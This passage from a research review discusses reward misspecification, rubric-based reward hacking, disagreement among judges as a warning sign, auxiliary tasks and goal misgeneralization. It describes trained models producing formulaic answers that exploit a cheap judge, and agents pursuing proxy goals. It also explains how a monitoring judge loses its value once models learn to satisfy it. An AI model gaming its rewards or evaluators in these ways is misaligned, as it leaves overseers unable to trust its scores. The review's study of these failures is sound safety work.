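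| Attributes in the proxy | Final value of each | Final value of each omitted attribute | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 0 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 5 | none omitted | 20 |

Here each added channel helps because it perfectly measures something that matters. But with three of the four attributes included, the robot still destroys the fourth completely. If that attribute could fall much further, the loss could exceed any gain on the others. Using the minimum of the channels instead of their sum would lead to the same final states, because the minimum would also leave out the fourth attribute.

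The theorem describes endless optimisation, but real training stops. In the paper's example, utility rises before it falls, so stopping early could leave the person better off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the robot can help if it leaves the omitted attributes unchanged, or if the person keeps revising the proxy to cover whatever currently matters most, provided the robot doesn't change the world too quickly between revisions. The first remedy is hard to apply to attributes that nobody has listed.

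Besides omitting a concern, a proxy reward can give concerns the wrong weights, measure a concern by the wrong quantity, or measure it in only part of the area that matters (*The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, 2022). Adding a channel can correct an omission, but it also adds a weight and a measurement, and either could be wrong.

### Disagreement as a warning

Even if a designer can't find a safe way to combine the channels, comparing them may reveal a hack. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical rubrics with a cheap judge, GPT-4o mini. Every 20 updates, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose until about the 240th update. The stronger judge's score then fell from its peak of 31.2%, while the cheap judge's kept rising to 72%.

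A constant difference in strictness between the judges could explain the gap, but not why one curve falls while the other rises. Yang and colleagues accept that the stronger judge's errors might have changed as the answers did, so they also checked which criteria the judges disagreed about and how the answers had changed. Both checks suggested that the answers had become formulaic in ways that suited the cheaper judge. The stronger judge costs 20 times as much, so developers would rather not use it for every answer.

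Yang and colleagues also tried to make the rubric harder to exploit by ignoring a random 30–50% of its criteria at each update. With half of them ignored, the stronger judge's score for the largest model late in training rose from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. The score still fell from its peak, but by less. Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria test for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being ignored, all three are ignored at once only 12.5% of the time, so a trick that satisfies them usually still earns reward. Dropping similar criteria as a group improved the results further.

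*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) builds known biases into a judge, so researchers can tell when a model starts to exploit them and can test warning signs against a known answer. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair a rubric's defects before training begins.

Agreement among reward models is less informative than disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues found that their reward models disagreed more as training went on, which is a useful warning, but the models all gave high scores to answers formatted as lists. With several objectives, disagreement is also ambiguous, because a falling brevity score may mean that the model being trained has found a way to exploit the reward, or that it has started to explain its answers properly.

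### When another channel helps

Adding another estimate of the same objective helps to the extent that its errors differ from those of the existing estimates. Different pretraining helped more than a different random seed, and the errors of a judge from another company or a check that runs the code might differ even more. Developers can then use a cautious rule to combine the scores, provided they are on the same scale.

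An added objective should cover something important that the existing reward leaves out, such as false claims in a rubric that mostly rewards content. The rule for combining the rewards should also prevent an easy gain from offsetting a loss on the main task. Making the extra reward conditional on success at that task has the best support so far, but only where there is a clear main task and a sound way to check it. Li and colleagues found a test that takes little compute and can be run first. They briefly trained a model on each reward alone and measured how far it moved from its original behaviour. The easy rewards moved it 2.8 to 23 times as far per token as correctness did, which suggests that a model could earn them through some strange shortcut. However, a small movement doesn't prove that a reward is sound.

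Some channels may be more useful for monitoring training than as part of the reward. Training doesn't directly push the model to satisfy a judge used only for monitoring, so that judge's score can still reveal a trick that works on the training judge. Once developers add the monitoring judge to the reward, the model learns to satisfy it too, and they need another independent check.

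## Signals that help learning and objectives that are pursued: effects on goal robustness

A training signal can help an agent learn without giving it another goal. Auxiliary signals work this way, for example by improving the agent's vision or memory. A terminal objective is something the agent pursues as an end in itself, so it can compete with the task.

To tell whether an agent pursues a signal or only learns from it, a designer can make the agent choose between the signal and task reward. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 for each parcel, and a flashing sign on its route causes large changes in its camera image. A robot that was rewarded for such changes in training may stop at the sign and deliver nothing, while one that used them only to improve its vision should go past. Agents trained with curiosity bonuses can fail this test, as the noisy TV experiment showed.

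Removing the signal after training is a weaker test, because a robot that has learned to stop at flashing signs will still stop there without the bonus if it is no longer learning.

### Auxiliary tasks

Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, trained an agent to collect apples and find a goal in three-dimensional mazes. One network turned the images into an internal description, which the agent used to choose actions. The researchers attached extra tasks to this network:

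- Pixel control: for each square of a grid laid over the image, learn a policy that changes the pixels there as much as possible.
- Reward prediction: given three recent images, predict whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero.
- Value replay: train the critic again on stored experience.

With pixel control, the network's parameters are adjusted to increase

task reward earned by π + λ × (reward 1 earned by π₁ + reward 2 earned by π₂ + …)

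Each extra reward applies only to its own policy, which the agent never uses to act. This differs from a curiosity bonus, which is added to the task reward that trains the acting policy. A pixel policy might still learn to prefer a noisy TV, but the policy that acts would get no reward for watching it.

Because the extra tasks were not used to choose actions, the researchers also had more freedom in training them. Rewards were rare, so they drew half of the reward-prediction examples from moments just before a reward. A critic trained on this mixture would greatly overestimate reward. The mixture did not cause that problem here because the reward predictor was used only to shape the shared network.

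The agent averaged 87% of an expert's score on the mazes, compared with 54% for the same kind of learner without the extra tasks, and it learned about ten times faster. Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate the idea with the example of a baby that tries to see as much red as possible. The baby has to learn to pick up red things, move towards them and get its parents to fetch them, and these skills are useful for other goals.

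Designers still use auxiliary tasks in this way. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the extra outputs play no part in choosing actions after training. They help most when the agent has to predict something relevant to the task that it can't currently see, because the network then has to remember or infer it. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses predictions only to improve the agent's internal description, not to plan, and concludes that good descriptions are a key part of agents that learn many tasks.

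An auxiliary task can still affect behaviour indirectly, because it shares a network with the policy that acts. *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) warns that weighting pixel control too heavily could bias the network towards whatever changes the image most, which might lead the agent to noisy places. That is a conjecture, but there is evidence that auxiliary tasks can do harm. In *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025), a task in which the critic predicted its own next internal description was crucial for learning in some environments and harmful in others. A designer therefore has to test the trained agent, even if the acting policy never received a reward for the auxiliary task.

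### Habits that nobody pursues

The brain's action errors show that a teaching signal can reduce the reward an animal gets even if the animal doesn't pursue the signal. These errors seem to be auxiliary, since mice didn't seek them out, but they still create habits that can lead to less reward.

Suppose a mouse has turned left after a low sound so often that the turn has become a strong habit, and the water then moves to the right-hand port. In a model that adds habits to preferences learned from reward, the mouse will keep turning left until those preferences favour the right more strongly than the habit favours the left. Meanwhile, it misses the water and gains nothing else it wants.

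The choice test would not detect this problem, because the mouse isn't giving up water to get an action error. A designer who copied the signal would also need to change the task reward after long training and measure how quickly the agent adapts.

### One outer objective, many inner rewards

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, study how rewards might evolve. They distinguish reward, which an agent uses to learn during its life, from fitness, which measures how well that whole life went and which the agent never learns from directly. An outer search tries many reward functions and keeps the one that gives the highest average fitness.

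In one experiment, fitness was the amount of food an agent ate. The agent lived on a grid with two boxes in different corners. To eat, it had to open a closed box and take the food on the very next step, before the food escaped. In one version there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, and these were the best ones they found for that version:

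| Situation | Best reward overall | Best reward based only on eating |
|---|---|---|
| Has just eaten, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Has just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, has just opened a box | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, otherwise | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The best reward made opening a box slightly better for a hungry agent than doing anything else. The agent therefore practised opening boxes before there was any food, and was ready when the food arrived. Agents rewarded only for eating tended to wait beside one box.

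Some other reward functions made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents didn't take the time to eat. By the choice test, opening boxes had become a terminal objective for them.

In another experiment, a worm was hidden at the end of one of three corridors, and a new worm appeared at the end of a different corridor whenever the agent ate one. The agent's planning program assumed that the agent could see everything relevant, so it kept expecting worms where it had found them before. The reward was

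β₁ × (1 if the agent has just eaten) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. Repeating an action after two steps gives 0.5 for the second part, and repeating it after 100 steps gives 0.99.

| Reward | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Only for eating | 1.1 |
| None, so the agent moved at random | 60.5 |
| Weights of 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for actions not taken recently | 408.7 |

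An agent rewarded only for eating got stuck and ate almost nothing. The best reward gave nearly seven times as much weight to exploring as to eating, although exploring by itself had no effect on fitness.

A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged, like the potential-based bonus described earlier, wouldn't have had the same effect. Singh and colleagues point out that its influence fades as the agent learns, so it might not have lasted through 10,000 steps without food. It also can't help an agent whose planning is too limited to find the best policy. So the rewards that helped these agents most permanently changed what they pursued.

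Such a reward can be an end for the agent but only a means to fitness, as exploring was. Singh and colleagues argue that the same is true of all an animal's basic rewards, and that they differ only in how directly they contribute to reproduction. Sex contributes more directly than childhood play, but both are only predictors of reproductive success. Hunger, fear and curiosity can all be means to reproduction and still make the animal want things for their own sake.

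This is a mixed precedent for AI design because inner rewards can make a limited learner much more successful in the environments that shaped those rewards, but the learner may keep pursuing them after they stop serving the outer objective. The experiments don't show that an agent needs several reward channels, because each winning reward function combined its parts into a single number.

### Byrnes's three kinds of dopamine signal

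Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposes in *Big picture of phasic dopamine* (2021) that dopamine trains different parts of the brain in three ways. He compares them to the marks a teacher might put on a test:

| Kind of signal | On the test | In an animal |
|---|---|---|
| General reward | One overall grade | Pain is bad and food is good, whatever the animal was doing |
| Local reward | A grade for each page | A note sounded right |
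| Supervised error | The correct answer to a question | The animal should have flinched just before something hit it |

The general reward suits decisions that involve very different concerns, such as whether to go out in the rain for food. Local rewards help because a shared signal can punish one part of the brain for another part's mistake. Suppose a pilot and a gunner share one score. If the pilot's flying is worth +1 and the gunner's shooting −3, both receive −2, and the pilot learns to avoid something that worked. Over many flights these errors should average out, but they slow learning. Supervised error signals are possible only where the brain can tell afterwards what it should have done.

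Only the general reward describes what the whole animal pursues. A local reward trains one circuit, and the supervised predictors don't pursue anything. Byrnes gives the example of a restaurant at the end of a frightening drive. After a few visits, the thought of going there activates predictions of both fear and good food. The hypothalamus and brainstem, which Byrnes believes contain mostly inborn circuits, then use both predictions to judge the plan.

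The best evidence for local rewards comes from songbirds. Byrnes cites work in which fewer than 15% of the dopamine cells in the ventral tegmental area projected to the brain's singing system. Those cells signaled errors in the song, while most of the others carried no information about singing.

The rest of the proposal is less certain. In January 2023, Byrnes added a notice that the article has important errors. He later wrote that nearly all of its neuroanatomy is at least partly wrong and that he no longer knows why he believed its account of how the brain computes reward prediction errors. He mostly stands by its arguments that several signals would be useful. His later series, *Intro to brain-like AGI safety*, keeps the predictors trained by supervised learning and puts them in a loop with the inborn circuits.

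Several experiments could test the three-way division:

- Train an animal to make a movement until it is routine, then add a small weight to the limb. Byrnes suggests that local rewards in movement regions reflect effort and speed, so dopamine there should dip when the movement takes more effort than expected. An action prediction error should hardly change, because the animal is still making the expected movement.
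- Release dopamine in a region while its cells are quiet. On Byrnes's account, the cells should respond more in similar situations later if the region learns by supervision, and less if it learns from reward.
- Record dopamine in regions that control different reactions, such as flinching and salivating. Each region should receive its own error. Byrnes had found no strong evidence for or against this.

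Byrnes also suggests that dopamine in the tail of the striatum rewards the visual system for finding threats. A lion in the grass is bad for the animal, but the circuit that directed attention to it worked correctly. If Byrnes is right, stimulating these dopamine cells while an animal looks at a harmless object should make it look at such objects more often. Mice avoided a port after such stimulation, which fits a threat signal more directly than a reward for finding threats.

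### How an agent learns the wrong goal

An agent can start pursuing a stand-in for the intended goal even if designers never reward the stand-in itself. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze where it earned reward only by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good plan. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent gave up some reward by going out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures, in a corner of the screen, of keys it already held.

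Langosco and colleagues list two conditions for this kind of failure. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that work in new situations, and a proxy must correlate with the intended goal during training but not later. The agent is more likely to learn a proxy that is simpler than the goal or gives more frequent feedback.

The CoinRun agent, which had always found the coin at the end of the level, met both conditions. Its failure is easy to underestimate because an agent that ignores the coin still runs into it fairly often. In the replication described in *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected 59.13% of the coins after they were moved, while a baseline agent collected 55.50%. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin, and its small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

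Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic. Across 950 images, it predicted a much higher value when the agent was at the end of the level, but the coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent reached it in 114 episodes and ran through it in all of them, although the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall. The actor had therefore learned to go right, even though the critic had learned to value the wall. This suggests that a critic that values the right thing may still fail to give the actor the right goal.

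It is also hard to guess which stand-in an agent will learn. An agent that had learned to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape in that experiment. Shape usually mattered more in the mazes of Brown and Young.

#### Finding the cases that separate the goals

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured how many training levels must distinguish the goal from its stand-in. In one environment, a mouse looked for cheese that was usually in the corner of a maze. If the cheese is worth 1 and lies elsewhere in 1% of the mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses only about 0.01 on average, so ordinary training may leave that policy in place.

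Their remedy uses regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the agent's return. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of about 1 in every maze where it misses the cheese, so a training program that looks for high-regret levels will find those mazes and use them more often. The researchers prove that if an agent's worst regret is close to the lowest possible, it can't do badly in any available level by pursuing a stand-in for the intended goal.

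In two environments, ordinary training led to the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the right one. In a third, the threshold was about 1%. In the cheese maze, every regret-based version avoided the wrong goal when 1% of levels distinguished the two. The most advanced version, which edited levels and had access to the best possible return for each, did so at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%.

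The program can find levels that separate the goals only if the training levels include some or its edits create them. It also needs a reward that is correct in those rare levels. In the keys-and-chests environment, the level-editing version did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best possible return from the agent's own attempts.

All these agents learned from a single reward. The researchers made the agents' goals more robust by changing the training situations, not by adding a reward channel.

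### What a second reward channel could add

Suppose a designer rewards the CoinRun agent separately for touching the coin and for reaching the end of the level, and each episode stops when it does either:

| Level | Agent that seeks the coin | Agent that runs to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end | coin 1, end 1 | coin 1, end 1 |
| Coin elsewhere | coin 1, end 0 | coin 0, end 1 |

If every training level is like the first row, no weighted sum, minimum or constraint can favour the agent that seeks the coin.

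If training includes levels like the one in the second row, the coin reward alone already favours the right policy, by 1 to 0. Adding the end reward with equal weight would remove that advantage, because both policies would then earn 1. A second channel is more useful when the first gives no signal, or a wrong one, in the cases that separate the goals. For example, if the original reward program detected coins only at the end of a level, a second program that detected them anywhere would provide the missing information, as long as training included levels with coins elsewhere.

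An auxiliary task might also help by making the intended goal easier to learn. A designer could train the network to predict the coin's position, so that it would learn to represent the coin. This could still fail in the original levels, where the network could predict the position by finding the end wall.

Adding the right reward later may not fully correct the goal. Brown and Young found an effect that resembles blocking in rats: when two successive goals share a feature, the agent values that feature more and learns less about what is new. For example, an agent that learns to seek a red cross and then a red ring values the ring's shape much less than it would if the first goal had been a different colour.

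#### The comparison that is missing

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have directly tested whether agents with one reward or agents with several are better at pursuing the intended goal when it diverges from a proxy. Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025) came closest in *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to control a simulated one-legged robot while its physical properties varied. One agent learned from a single reward, a fixed sum of terms for speed, effort and staying upright. Others received separate rewards, including one for keeping the body high, and learned policies for many different weightings of those rewards.

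The researchers then scored all the agents on the fixed sum. The agent trained on that sum had learned only one way of moving, and several of the agents with separate rewards beat it in six test environments. On ordinary ground, the best weights favoured speed and the robot leaned forward, while on slippery ground they gave more importance to height and the robot stayed upright.

This is good evidence that having several policies to choose from can help when conditions vary. But the researchers picked the best policy for each environment after seeing the scores. They gave the single-reward agent an equal number of attempts, but all used the same policy. The test environments were mostly at the extremes of the training range, not beyond it. Because the experiment measured return, it doesn't show whether any agent was pursuing a stand-in for the intended goal.

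Separate rewards also did not make the agents generalise well overall. On a scale where 1 means matching the best known trade-offs in every environment, the best agent scored 0.66 in a simple moon-landing task and 0.07 in Super Mario Bros. When Teoh and colleagues left one Mario stage out of training, performance on that stage was negligible. The earlier experiment in which separate networks recovered from a disturbance isn't evidence of good generalisation either, because those networks kept learning after the disturbance.

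A direct comparison could train three agents on CoinRun: one with only the coin reward, one with the sum of the coin reward and a second reward, and one with a separate critic for each reward. The agents would need the same observations, similar numbers of parameters and equal amounts of training. Researchers could place the coin away from the end in 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the training levels, then stop all learning and move the coin in every test level. They would have to repeat each training run many times and measure how much more often each agent collected the coin than an agent that couldn't see it.

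The second reward should sometimes be the stand-in and sometimes an independent measure of the intended goal. Separate critics would have a real advantage if the agent using them learned to seek the coin from fewer separating levels than the agent with the summed reward. If they helped even with 0% separating levels, they must have changed what was easy for the network to learn, because the rewards would contain no information about which goal the designer intended.
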